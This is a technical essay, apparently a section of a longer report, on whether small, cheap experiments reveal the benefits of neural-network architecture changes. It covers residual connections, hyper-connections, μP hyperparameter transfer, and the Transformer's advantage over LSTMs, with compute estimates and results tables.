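| Size (parameters of the standard Transformer) | Standard | Gated | Evolved | Convolution | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Small (60 million) | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| Base (223 million) | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| Large (738 million) | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | not given |

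Tay and colleagues conclude that the best architecture can change with size, and that the standard Transformer scales best even though it does not lead at every size. Some of the reversals are weak evidence that size changes the ranking. At the tiny size, the Evolved Transformer led by only 0.02 and had 19 million parameters, compared with the standard model's 16 million. The gated version had 26 million, which may explain part of the lead it lost at larger sizes.

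The convolution model is a cleaner case, since at the tiny size it nearly matched the standard Transformer in parameters and operations. Its loss was 0.03 higher at that size and 0.26 higher at the largest. Small models still showed its weakness when compared on more than one loss figure. The gap grew from 0.03 to 0.08 to 0.20 over the three smallest sizes, and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the tiny convolution model scored 51.1 against the standard Transformer's 69.3.

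### Carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones

Even a good innovation's benefit can appear to shrink as models grow if its settings suit only the small model. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier with the usual settings shifted about tenfold as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network trained very badly or not at all.

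This happens because each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. At the start of training the signals are random and largely cancel, so the sum of n of them grows only as √n. Training then adjusts the connections in a coordinated way, so the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as n. The same learning rate therefore changes a wide network's output much more than a narrow one's.

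Yang and colleagues correct for this with a set of scaling rules called the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP. With the Adam optimizer, for example, the learning rate for the connections between hidden layers is proportional to 1/width. Other rules cover the initial size of the output layer's parameters and the scaling of attention. Under μP, the best settings stay nearly the same as the network widens, so a researcher can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one.

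"Tensor Programs V" tuned a 13-million-parameter model and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The larger model beat BERT-large's published scores, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings from a 40-million-parameter model also beat the published scores of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, with tuning that took 7% of the compute for the full training run. Published scores can be easier to beat than a carefully tuned baseline, though, and the original developers may have tuned less carefully.

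The method's theory covers only width. For depth, batch size and training length, Yang and colleagues offer only experimental evidence from Transformers. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, do not transfer. Correcting the learning rate alone is also not enough, because every relevant setting has to follow the method's rules.

### A test from 2026

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent tested more recent Transformer modifications at two sizes. They trained 19 at 1.2 billion parameters and 12 of those again at 3 billion, using about 23 billion tokens per run. They mainly measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, so they treat gains below about 0.5 points as noise. The real noise may be larger, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the three runs also differed in data order.

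Six modifications beat the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline by more than two standard deviations. But with 19 comparisons, there is a 62% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold, and only two modifications remained significant after correcting for this. Seven promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, including some whose gains at the smaller size were within the noise. Their ranking changed a lot, however. The best modification at 1.2 billion came sixth at 3 billion, and the best at 3 billion had been seventh at 1.2 billion.

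This suggests that small experiments can work as a filter but may not be reliable for choosing among close competitors. The extrapolation is also short, since the larger runs used only about 2.5 times the compute of the smaller ones. All seven comparisons at 3 billion share a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would have inflated all seven leads. However, the smallest lead was 0.93 points, more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size, so an unlucky baseline probably does not explain the whole pattern.

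Loss would have been a poor measure of how much some modifications hurt benchmark accuracy. Replacing the usual attention formula with one based on the sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. A small experiment judged on loss would still have ranked the sigmoid version below the baseline, but would have made the difference look small.

HybridNorm, one of the two modifications that survived the statistical correction, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known instability that gets worse with depth. They had kept the learning rate the same at both sizes and accept that different settings might have made training stable, so the failure may have come from reusing hyperparameters rather than from the modification itself.

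## Residual connections

By 2015 the leading image-recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers. Past a certain depth, extra layers made plain networks (ones whose layers simply follow one another) worse, so researchers could not keep improving them just by adding layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) called this the degradation problem and proposed residual connections as a remedy. These connections are now part of nearly every large network, including the Transformer.

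### The degradation problem

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. Overfitting does not explain why the deeper network did worse, because an overfitted network memorises its training examples and so has a low training error, even though it does badly on new examples.

This is odd, because a 56-layer network can do anything a 20-layer network can. Extending the trained 20-layer network with 36 layers that each pass their input on unchanged would leave its error exactly the same. So some parameters for the 56-layer network match the 20-layer network's error, but training fails to find them.

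He and colleagues trained for three times as long and still saw the problem. They also doubted the usual explanation, vanishing gradients, in which the correction signal shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the layers. Their networks used batch normalization, which keeps signals at a steady size, and they checked that the gradients were healthy. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the cause for later work.

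### Adding the input back

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

Here F is the block's ordinary computation, usually two or three layers. If a block should ideally leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which He and colleagues thought would be easier than training several layers to copy their input. The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no compute, so plain and residual networks of the same depth are easy to compare fairly.

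The effect on a deep network becomes clear if we apply the formula repeatedly. Write x_l for the input to block l. Then for any later block L,

x_L = x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_{l+1}(x_{l+1}) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

The early signal x_l reaches block L intact, with the work of the blocks in between added on top. Training depends on the derivative, which measures how much a small change in x_l alters x_L. If we treat each signal as a single number, the chain rule gives

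plain network: dx_L/dx_l = F′_l × F′_{l+1} × … × F′_{L−1}

residual network: dx_L/dx_l = (1 + F′_l) × (1 + F′_{l+1}) × … × (1 + F′_{L−1})

Multiplying out the second product gives 1 plus terms that contain the F′s, and the 1 is the direct path. If a plain network has 50 blocks and each F′ is 0.8, the product is about 0.00001, and early layers receive almost no correction. If the F′s in a residual network of the same depth alternate between 0.2 and −0.2, the product is about 0.36. The residual product can still vanish, as it would if every F′ were −0.2, or explode, reaching about 9,000 if every F′ were 0.2. But the shortcut makes a derivative near 1 the natural starting point, while a plain network needs careful balancing to reach it. This may not be the whole reason the remedy worked for He and colleagues, who doubted that vanishing gradients were the problem.

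### LSTM gates and Highway Networks

The idea of carrying a signal forward by addition is older than residual networks. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory, and learned gates control how much each step changes it. A recurrent network that reads 100 words is in effect 100 layers deep, so its designers faced the problem of training deep networks early.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same device to ordinary layers, seven months before the paper on residual networks. They describe the experiments in a fuller version, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015). Each layer computes

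y = H(x) × T(x) + x × (1 − T(x))

where H is the ordinary layer and T is a gate between 0 and 1. When T is near 0, the layer copies its input and the derivative is near 1. When T is near 1, it behaves like a plain layer. Srivastava and colleagues started the gates mostly closed, so that a new network mainly copied. With a starting bias of −3, for example, each layer passes on about 95% of its input. That still leaves only about 9% on the direct path after 49 layers, whereas a residual connection always passes on 100%.

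Srivastava et al. compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters to give the plain networks a fair chance. Plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers but much worse at 50 and 100. Highway networks did about equally well at every depth, and at 100 layers their loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

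These networks had only about 5,000 parameters per layer. By the counting rule, one pass of the 100-layer network over MNIST's 60,000 training images takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so even 1,000 passes would take only about 2 × 10^14. Both the problem and a working remedy could therefore be seen in training runs that each used less than a thousandth of AlexNet's training compute, although the search over settings multiplied the total.

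However, Highway Networks did not show that great depth improved results. The 100-layer network was no better than the 10-layer one. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer version had an error of 8.80% and a 19-layer version 7.54%, though the deeper one had only about half as many parameters.

### The residual experiments and their compute

Kaiming He and colleagues used two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, while ImageNet has 1.28 million much larger training images in 1,000 classes.

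Their paper gives layer costs in "FLOPs", but it counts a multiplication and an addition together as one, so under the counting rule training on one image takes six times the printed figure. They list no costs for the CIFAR-10 networks, but the design makes these simple to work out. A typical early layer turns 16 channels into 16 others on a 32 by 32 grid, using 3 by 3 filters, which takes 16 × 16 × 9 × 1,024 ≈ 2.4 million multiply-adds. Later layers have smaller grids and more channels, and cost the same. For 56 layers that comes to about 125 million per image. Multiplying by the batch size and the number of training steps gives

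56 layers on CIFAR-10: 6 × 1.25 × 10^8 × 128 × 64,000 ≈ 6 × 10^15 FLOP

152 layers on ImageNet: 6 × 1.13 × 10^10 × 256 × 600,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP

The ImageNet figures are upper limits, because the paper says "up to" 600,000 steps. Error in the table is the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong, measured on the test set for CIFAR-10 and the validation set for ImageNet.

| Network | Compute for one run (FLOP) | Plain error | Residual error |
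|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 2 × 10^15 | curve only | 8.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 3 × 10^15 | curve only | 7.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 44 layers | 5 × 10^15 | curve only | 7.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 6 × 10^15 | curve only | 6.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 1.2 × 10^16 | above 60% | 6.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,202 layers | 1.4 × 10^17 | – | 7.93% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 1.7 × 10^18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
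| ImageNet, 34 layers | 3.3 × 10^18 | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 1.0 × 10^19 | – | 21.43% |

With residual connections, error fell as depth increased from 20 to 110 layers. The 110-layer network's 6.43% error is the best of five runs, but the average of those runs, 6.61%, is also lower than the 56-layer network's error. Without residual connections, the 110-layer network barely learned.

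Four training runs, of plain and residual networks at 20 and 56 layers, are enough to show both the problem and the solution. Together they take about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, under 4% of AlexNet's training compute. One H100 at 40% utilisation could in principle finish them in about 40 seconds. Kaiming He and colleagues used two GPUs for their runs.

The benefit of residual connections is clear in a deep network trained with little compute, but barely visible in a shallow one trained with far more. On ImageNet, the errors of the plain and residual 18-layer networks differ by only 0.06 percentage points, even though each network took about 270 times as much compute as a 56-layer CIFAR-10 run. Someone who had tried only the 18-layer comparison would have noticed that the residual network learned faster at first, but would probably have concluded that residual connections made little difference.

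*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reproduced the pattern in simplified networks, with ten random starts for each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and 1.5 in residual ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the 44-layer plain network needed a learning rate ten times lower than the others to train at all.

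The 1,202-layer network is harder to interpret. Its training error fell below 0.1%, so He and colleagues saw no sign of degradation, and they attributed its higher test error to overfitting because it had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 images. But *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) found that the original design's training loss got worse between 164 and 1,001 layers. One possible reason is that the original design sets negative values to zero after each addition, which partly obstructs the direct path. Residual connections seem to have moved the problem to much greater depths without removing it, and that flaw was also visible on CIFAR-10 with one GPU.

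### What ImageNet added

The nine networks in the main ImageNet comparison took up to about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP in total, close to the total for the published Transformer runs. This compute mostly served to persuade other researchers, who would have found the results hard to ignore. An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an error of 3.57%, compared with 6.7% for the previous year's winner. An image counted as correctly classified if the right label was among the first five guesses. *Deep Residual Learning*, the competition slides by He and colleagues, lists first places in all five main tracks of that year's ImageNet and COCO contests, with leads over second place of 11% to 27% in the four tracks other than classification.

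Experiments on ImageNet also provided some validation, showing that the benefit was not limited to tiny images and that added depth could keep improving results when there was enough data to prevent overfitting. Replacing an older network with a residual network in the same system improved object detection on COCO by 28% in relative terms. But ImageNet wasn't needed for the main finding, which Highway Networks had lacked. Experiments at 10^16 FLOP were enough to show that residual connections make extra depth help performance rather than hurt it.

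### Hyper-Connections

The residual connection stayed almost unchanged for years after 2015. Several teams have recently tried to improve on it, and their attempts are a chance to see whether small experiments are still enough to find such changes.

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2024) replaced the single stream of signals through the network with several parallel ones, usually four. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes its output back to all of them with learned weights. Another small learned matrix mixes the streams between layers. These changes add a negligible amount of arithmetic.

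Zhu and colleagues' baseline with about 1.2 billion parameters had a validation loss of 2.811 after 500 billion tokens. Hyper-connections with one stream gave a slightly worse loss of 2.819, but two streams gave 2.802 and four gave 2.781. At 7 billion parameters, four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559. The larger baseline used about 5.9 times as much compute as the smaller one and had a loss 0.23 lower, so the 0.030 drop from four streams at the smaller size is worth roughly 1.25 times the compute. They report a larger gain for a mixture-of-experts model, which learned 1.8 times faster than its baseline.

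These gains are much harder to see than the original one, where the difference between 60% and 6% error was obvious without statistics. But a careful experimenter could still detect a drop of 0.02 or 0.03 in loss, because it is several times the seed-to-seed variation of 0.005 that Narang and colleagues measured in a smaller model.

### An instability at 27 billion parameters

DeepSeek's *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested hyper-connections in a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters, 4.1 billion of them active per token. The loss rose suddenly around step 12,000 of 50,000.

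They traced this to the mixing matrices. In an ordinary residual network, the early signal arrives multiplied by 1, while hyper-connections multiply it by the product of all the mixing matrices along the way, and nothing keeps that product near 1. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest amplification reached about 3,000. The model has 60 layers if attention and feed-forward layers count separately, so an average amplification of 14% per layer would be enough to produce that. The same 14% over the 24 layers of DeepSeek's smallest test model would give only about 25, which might do no visible harm.

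DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old streams, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them, and the same holds for a product of such matrices. The computation only approximates the constraint, so the largest amplification was about 1.6 rather than 1. Training took 6.7% longer, and the final loss was 0.021 below the baseline's.

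The next table counts compute from active parameters and tokens.

| Method and model | Compute (FLOP) | Gain over baseline | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Connections, 1.2B | 3.5 × 10^21 | validation loss 0.030 lower | no spikes |
| Hyper-Connections, 7B | 2.1 × 10^22 | validation loss 0.022 lower | no spikes |
| Hyper-Connections, 27B mixture of experts | 6.5 × 10^21 | better on all 8 benchmarks | loss surge |
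| mHC, 27B mixture of experts | 6.5 × 10^21 | training loss 0.021 lower | stable |

Judging by the table, something besides scale must have contributed to the flaw in DeepSeek's model, perhaps the experts or the training settings. ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter run used about three times as much compute as DeepSeek's and had slightly more layers, yet it had no spikes, while its baseline had many. DeepSeek's unstable model still beat its baseline on every benchmark in the comparison, so the small-scale finding that hyper-connections help was correct, and the larger run added a reason to repair them.

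Xie and colleagues also trained models with 3 and 9 billion parameters and found that the advantage of mHC shrank only slightly with size. Training the smaller model took about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or four days on one H100. That is well within reach of a small laboratory, though it is more than 20,000 times the compute of the 56-layer run on CIFAR-10. DeepSeek used mHC in its next main series of models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

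### Attention Residuals

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, changed a different part of the formula. In a standard residual network, a layer's input is the plain sum of everything the earlier layers have produced. The sum grows with depth, so each new layer makes up a smaller share of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the sum with a weighted average. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), slightly simplified,

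input to layer l = α_{l,0} v_0 + α_{l,1} v_1 + … + α_{l,l−1} v_{l−1}

where v_0 is the representation of the token that enters the network, each later v is the output of one layer, and the weights α are positive and sum to 1. The weights depend on the token, so a layer can draw heavily on one early layer for one word and on a different layer for the next.

Chen and colleagues report that the improvement was consistent across model sizes in scaling-law experiments. One reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Attention Residuals*, put the compute-equivalent gain at 1.25 for a less resource-intensive version that groups layers into blocks. Chen's team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the counting rule. The model improved on every task they evaluated. It was separate from Moonshot's released Kimi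 Linear model, which has the same underlying design but uses ordinary residual addition (*Attention Residuals*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website). Another team has since used the block version in an 80-billion-parameter model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

Memory limits the full version before computation does, because the network has to keep every earlier layer's output. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) includes comparisons at up to 7.6 billion parameters, but it omits the full version from the largest one because of memory constraints. A laboratory with few chips might therefore be able to measure the gain in small models but not test the full method in a large one.

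*Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), a much smaller study, introduces another wider residual path and fits scaling laws to models with 70 to 626 million parameters. The baseline needs 1.30 times as much compute as the new design to reach a loss of 3.00. The larger studies found gains of about this size, but nobody yet knows whether this one will last, and the ByteDance experiments give a reason for caution. Zhu and colleagues also tested two rival ways of widening the residual path, Altup and ResiDual, in their 1.2-billion-parameter model. Both beat the baseline early in training but had fallen behind it by 500 billion tokens. A team that had only enough compute for the first part of those runs would have picked two methods that made the model worse.

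## Attention and the Transformer against recurrent networks

The Transformer has residual connections, but its main novelty is how it processes sequences such as sentences. Before 2017, most researchers used recurrent networks for this. Others have since measured how the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks changes with compute, so it is a good case for asking whether a small experiment would have revealed that advantage.

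### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state, which has to hold everything the network remembers. At step t it combines the new token x_t with the previous state:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

W and U are tables of parameters that stay the same at every step, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Each step rewrites the whole state, so information from early words fades quickly, as does the correction signal that training sends back to those words.

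The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a separate memory c_t:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

Here g_t is new content, and f_t and i_t are gates between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token and its own previous output. If f_t stays at 0.99, about 37% of a memory survives 100 steps, compared with about 0.003% if it stays at 0.9. The gates made it much easier to learn from long texts, but an LSTM still has to fit everything into a memory of fixed size and finish one token before starting the next.

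### Attention as an addition to recurrent networks

The first neural translation systems used two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into one list of numbers, from which a decoder wrote the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this compression was why such systems did badly on long sentences. They kept the encoder's state at every source word and let the decoder draw on all of them. Before it writes word i, the decoder computes

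e_{ij} = a(s_{i−1}, h_j)

α_{ij} = exp(e_{ij}) / (exp(e_{i1}) + exp(e_{i2}) + … + exp(e_{in}))

c_i = α_{i1} h_1 + α_{i2} h_2 + … + α_{in} h_n

where h_j is the encoder's state at source word j, s_{i−1} is the decoder's latest state, and a is a small network that scores how relevant each source word is. The second line, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The third takes a weighted average of the encoder's states. Training adjusts all the parts together, so nobody has to tell the system which words correspond.

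On English–French translation, adding attention to a model raised its BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. The models with and without attention each trained for about 110 hours on one GPU, but the one with attention made fewer than half as many updates because each took longer. Another attention model, trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, scored 21.50, also beating the plain model, which had trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

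Vaswani and colleagues later assumed 3.7 × 10^12 operations per second for a GPU of the same generation. At that speed, each of the 110-hour runs took about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly an hour on one H100 at 40% utilisation. A gain of nine BLEU points is obvious without statistical tests, so one GPU was enough to discover attention. But the new system still scored lower than Moses, an older phrase-based translation program, which scored 33.30. Bahdanau and colleagues beat Moses only after training for 252 hours, and only on sentences without rare words. The idea would have looked less impressive to anyone who judged it by whether it beat the best existing system.

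### The Transformer's mechanism

Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and dropped the recurrence. Their central formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, the network multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position contains, and the value is the information itself. The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and d is the number of entries in each query and key.

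The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives one score for each pair of tokens. The softmax turns each token's scores into weights, and multiplying by V takes the weighted average of the values. For example, if a token's scaled scores for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Dividing attention scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in the 2017 model, undivided scores would typically differ by around 8 or more. Since e^8 is about 3,000, one token would take almost all the weight, and training would barely adjust the rest.

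The base model runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own matrices. With a single head and the same amount of computation, the score on development data was 0.9 BLEU lower. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network adds a position-dependent pattern to each token's vector. During training, a mask gives later output tokens a weight of zero so that the model can't copy the tokens it has to predict. After attention, each token's vector passes separately through a small feed-forward network.

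### Lower loss per FLOP and more FLOP per hour

The Transformer can reach a lower loss than an LSTM with the same number of operations. Vaswani and colleagues argue that one reason is the distance information has to travel. In a recurrent network, information from the first word goes through 99 updates before it reaches the hundredth. Attention connects the two words directly, which makes their relationship easier to learn.

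The Transformer also gets more operations out of a GPU per hour of training. GPUs are fast only when they have many operations to run at once. During training the whole text is already available, so a Transformer can process all of its positions together, while a recurrent network must take them in order. Processing many sentences in parallel helps the recurrent network, but memory limits how many will fit. The Transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because it too has to produce one token before it can predict the next.

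For a text of n tokens and a network of width d, an attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations to compare all pairs of tokens, while a recurrent layer takes on the order of n × d². With 100 tokens and a width of 512, that is about 5 million operations for attention and 26 million for recurrence. These counts leave out the operations that produce the queries, keys and values, which also grow as n × d². When n is larger than d, attention takes more operations than recurrence, which matters for today's long documents.

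A compute-equivalent gain in FLOP measures only the Transformer's lower loss per operation, not its speed. A small team in 2017 with a few GPUs and a deadline would have benefited from both, so the Transformer should have looked better to them than a comparison at equal FLOP suggests.

### The translation results of 2017

The table gives the main results for single models. The compute figures are Vaswani and colleagues' own.

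| System | English–German BLEU | English–German compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | English–French compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent, with attention) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| MoE (recurrent, with mixture-of-experts layers) | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
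| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On English–German, the big Transformer used as much compute as GNMT, Google's previous system, and scored 3.8 points higher. On English–French it used about a sixth as much and scored 1.9 points higher. (The paper's running text gives 41.0 instead of 41.8, which would still be a lead.)

These figures can't separate the two advantages because Vaswani and colleagues used the hardware method, which counts any time a recurrent system's chips were idle as compute. The ratios are therefore closer to a comparison of GPU time than of arithmetic.

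The comparison also mixes the effects of the architecture and the training recipe, because the older scores came from earlier papers. In 2018 another team at Google built RNMT+, a recurrent translator with several of the techniques that had accompanied the Transformer, including multi-head attention and layer normalization. It scored slightly higher than the Transformer on both language pairs, so at least some of the 2017 lead came from techniques that also worked in recurrent networks. RNMT+ still used attention, which suggests that in translation, where most sentences are short, attention mattered more than removing recurrence. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a standard test of training speed that includes both GNMT and the Transformer, notes that GNMT, the older design without these upgrades, is less accurate on English–German.

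### Repeating the result on gaming cards

Other researchers soon trained the base Transformer on cheaper hardware. *Neutron* (2019) used two Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards, kept the original 100,000 training steps, and reports a better score than the 2017 paper. By the counting rule, the run needed about 10^18 FLOP, which two such cards can do in less than two days at typical utilisation.

*Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) trained a standard Transformer on a single GTX 1080 and got a BLEU score of 26.37 on English–German translation. This is 0.9 below the original Transformer's score and almost equal to the best earlier ensemble's 26.36. It is a good result for one model on one card, but if the Transformer's inventors had started with that score, they might have described the design as a way to match existing systems with less compute.

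The gap between the two scores is one sign that the early Transformer was sensitive to how it was trained. The 2017 recipe raised the learning rate gradually over the first 4,000 steps before lowering it again. Removing dropout lowered the score on development data by 1.2 BLEU points, a larger drop than going from eight heads to one. The choice of optimizer also mattered. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent (an older training rule than Adam) and a batch size above 128. A small laboratory could easily have afforded to train a Transformer, but it could also have picked settings that hid the design's advantages.

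### Scaling runs with very small models

The best evidence on whether the Transformer's advantage is visible at small scale comes from the scaling runs in the same paper. Its 2026 revision compares a modern Transformer, a "Retro Transformer" that reverses four later changes to make it more like the 2017 design, and a one-layer LSTM in the style of the best work before the Transformer. The Transformers have about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. All were trained on the same web text, in passages of 128 tokens, with 40 training tokens per parameter.

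After subtracting a loss floor of 1.9, the researchers fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponents are 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, and both improve faster than the LSTM.

| Comparison point | Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
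| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 |

The last figure is an extrapolation and is somewhat higher than two earlier estimates that the paper cites: 60 from a statistical analysis of published models, and 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. The figure of 29 probably also needs some extrapolation, because a 29-fold gain implies that the LSTM would need about 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, and the largest LSTM run took only about 10^17 by the counting rule.

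The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows a great deal with compute, but a very small run is enough to see it. At 10^16 FLOP, the fitted curves give a loss of about 5.3 for the LSTM and 4.7 for either Transformer. That difference of more than 0.5 is about 100 times the seed-to-seed standard deviation that Narang and colleagues measured in a larger model. The fitted curves for the modern Transformer and the LSTM would cross at about 10^13 FLOP, which is far less compute than any experiment that people would take seriously.

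The final experiments also used modest hardware. They took three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues trained one big Transformer for about as long on slightly older chips. A team in 2017 could therefore have measured both the gain and how it grows, if it had thought to fit such curves to both architectures.

### How far hindsight in tuning explains the gap

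Knowledge from after 2017 could have helped either side. The Retro Transformer, a 2017-style version, is a fairer test of what a researcher could have seen then, but even it uses an initialisation recipe from later language models and learning rates that the team tuned at many sizes. At a loss of 5.3, the fitted curves give the modern Transformer a gain of only 1.33 over the Retro version, which would leave the Retro version a gain of about 6 over the LSTM. On the individual training curves, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM falls to 5.9 and its gain over the Retro version rises to 2.7, which leaves the Retro version a gain of only about 2.2 over the LSTM. That would still lower the loss by roughly 0.2, which is easy to detect, but it would look more like a solid improvement than a revolution.

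The LSTM also got some help from hindsight. As described earlier, ignoring the published advice on dropout cut a small LSTM's loss by 0.6, about as much as the gap between the architectures at 10^16 FLOP. Another setting that nobody has tried might therefore close a good part of that gap.

The way the LSTM was trained may have put it at a disadvantage. Its training sent corrections back through at most 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens in a passage. This limit was ordinary practice for LSTMs, but it restricts what they can learn about longer passages. The LSTM's single layer is less likely to have hurt it, because a two-layer version did worse at every size. Gundlach and colleagues say that they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the scaling exponents.

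A mistake that hurt the LSTM equally at all sizes would move its curve up without changing how fast its loss improves with scale. To explain the difference in exponents, the mistake would have to get worse as the models grew. Evidence from speech makes that less likely. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) fitted scaling laws to speech models over a hundredfold range of model and dataset sizes. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The pattern therefore does not depend on one team's language-modelling code, though the same lack of experience with scaling LSTMs could affect both results.

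*Transformer in action* (2020) compares speech models on datasets of 9,000 to 2.2 million hours. Its research group had already found that Transformers were more accurate than a type of LSTM that reads a recording in both directions, but the paper notes that LSTMs remained common in voice interfaces because they can respond with very little delay.

### Whether small datasets hid the advantage

Language-modelling research before the Transformer relied heavily on small collections of text. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), which appeared a month after the Transformer paper, re-examined recent recurrent designs on two of them, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. With automatically tuned hyperparameters, ordinary LSTMs beat the newer designs that had been reported as improvements. Researchers had repeatedly mistaken the effect of poor LSTM tuning for progress,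 which would have been a good reason to distrust the next small-scale claim. The comparison did not include the Transformer, so it doesn't show that a tuned LSTM would have matched one.

The size of these datasets matters as much as the tuning. Penn Treebank has about a million words. At 40 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 25,000 parameters in one pass. A larger model has to go over the same text many times and starts to memorise it, so the model best protected against overfitting may win. The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs saw about 1.2 billion tokens. By the counting rule, it used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, less than half of AlexNet's training compute. Researchers in 2017 had access to that much compute, but using it to train the same model on Penn Treebank would have meant more than a thousand passes over the text.

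Larger datasets existed. The English–French material that Bahdanau and colleagues started from in 2014 contained 850 million words. The habit of testing on small benchmarks therefore probably did more than a shortage of compute to hide how well different language models would scale. Translation was a better test of scaling because its datasets were larger. Even the English–German one had about 4.5 million sentence pairs.

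The Transformer's advantage can sometimes show up on a small dataset, though. Vaswani and colleagues also tried their design on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure, with about 40,000 training sentences. A four-layer Transformer scored 91.3 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent system of the kind used for translation, trained on the same data. A recurrent network built specially for grammar scored slightly higher, at 91.7. So someone with only this dataset could have seen that the Transformer was a strong general-purpose design, but not that it would replace specialised ones.

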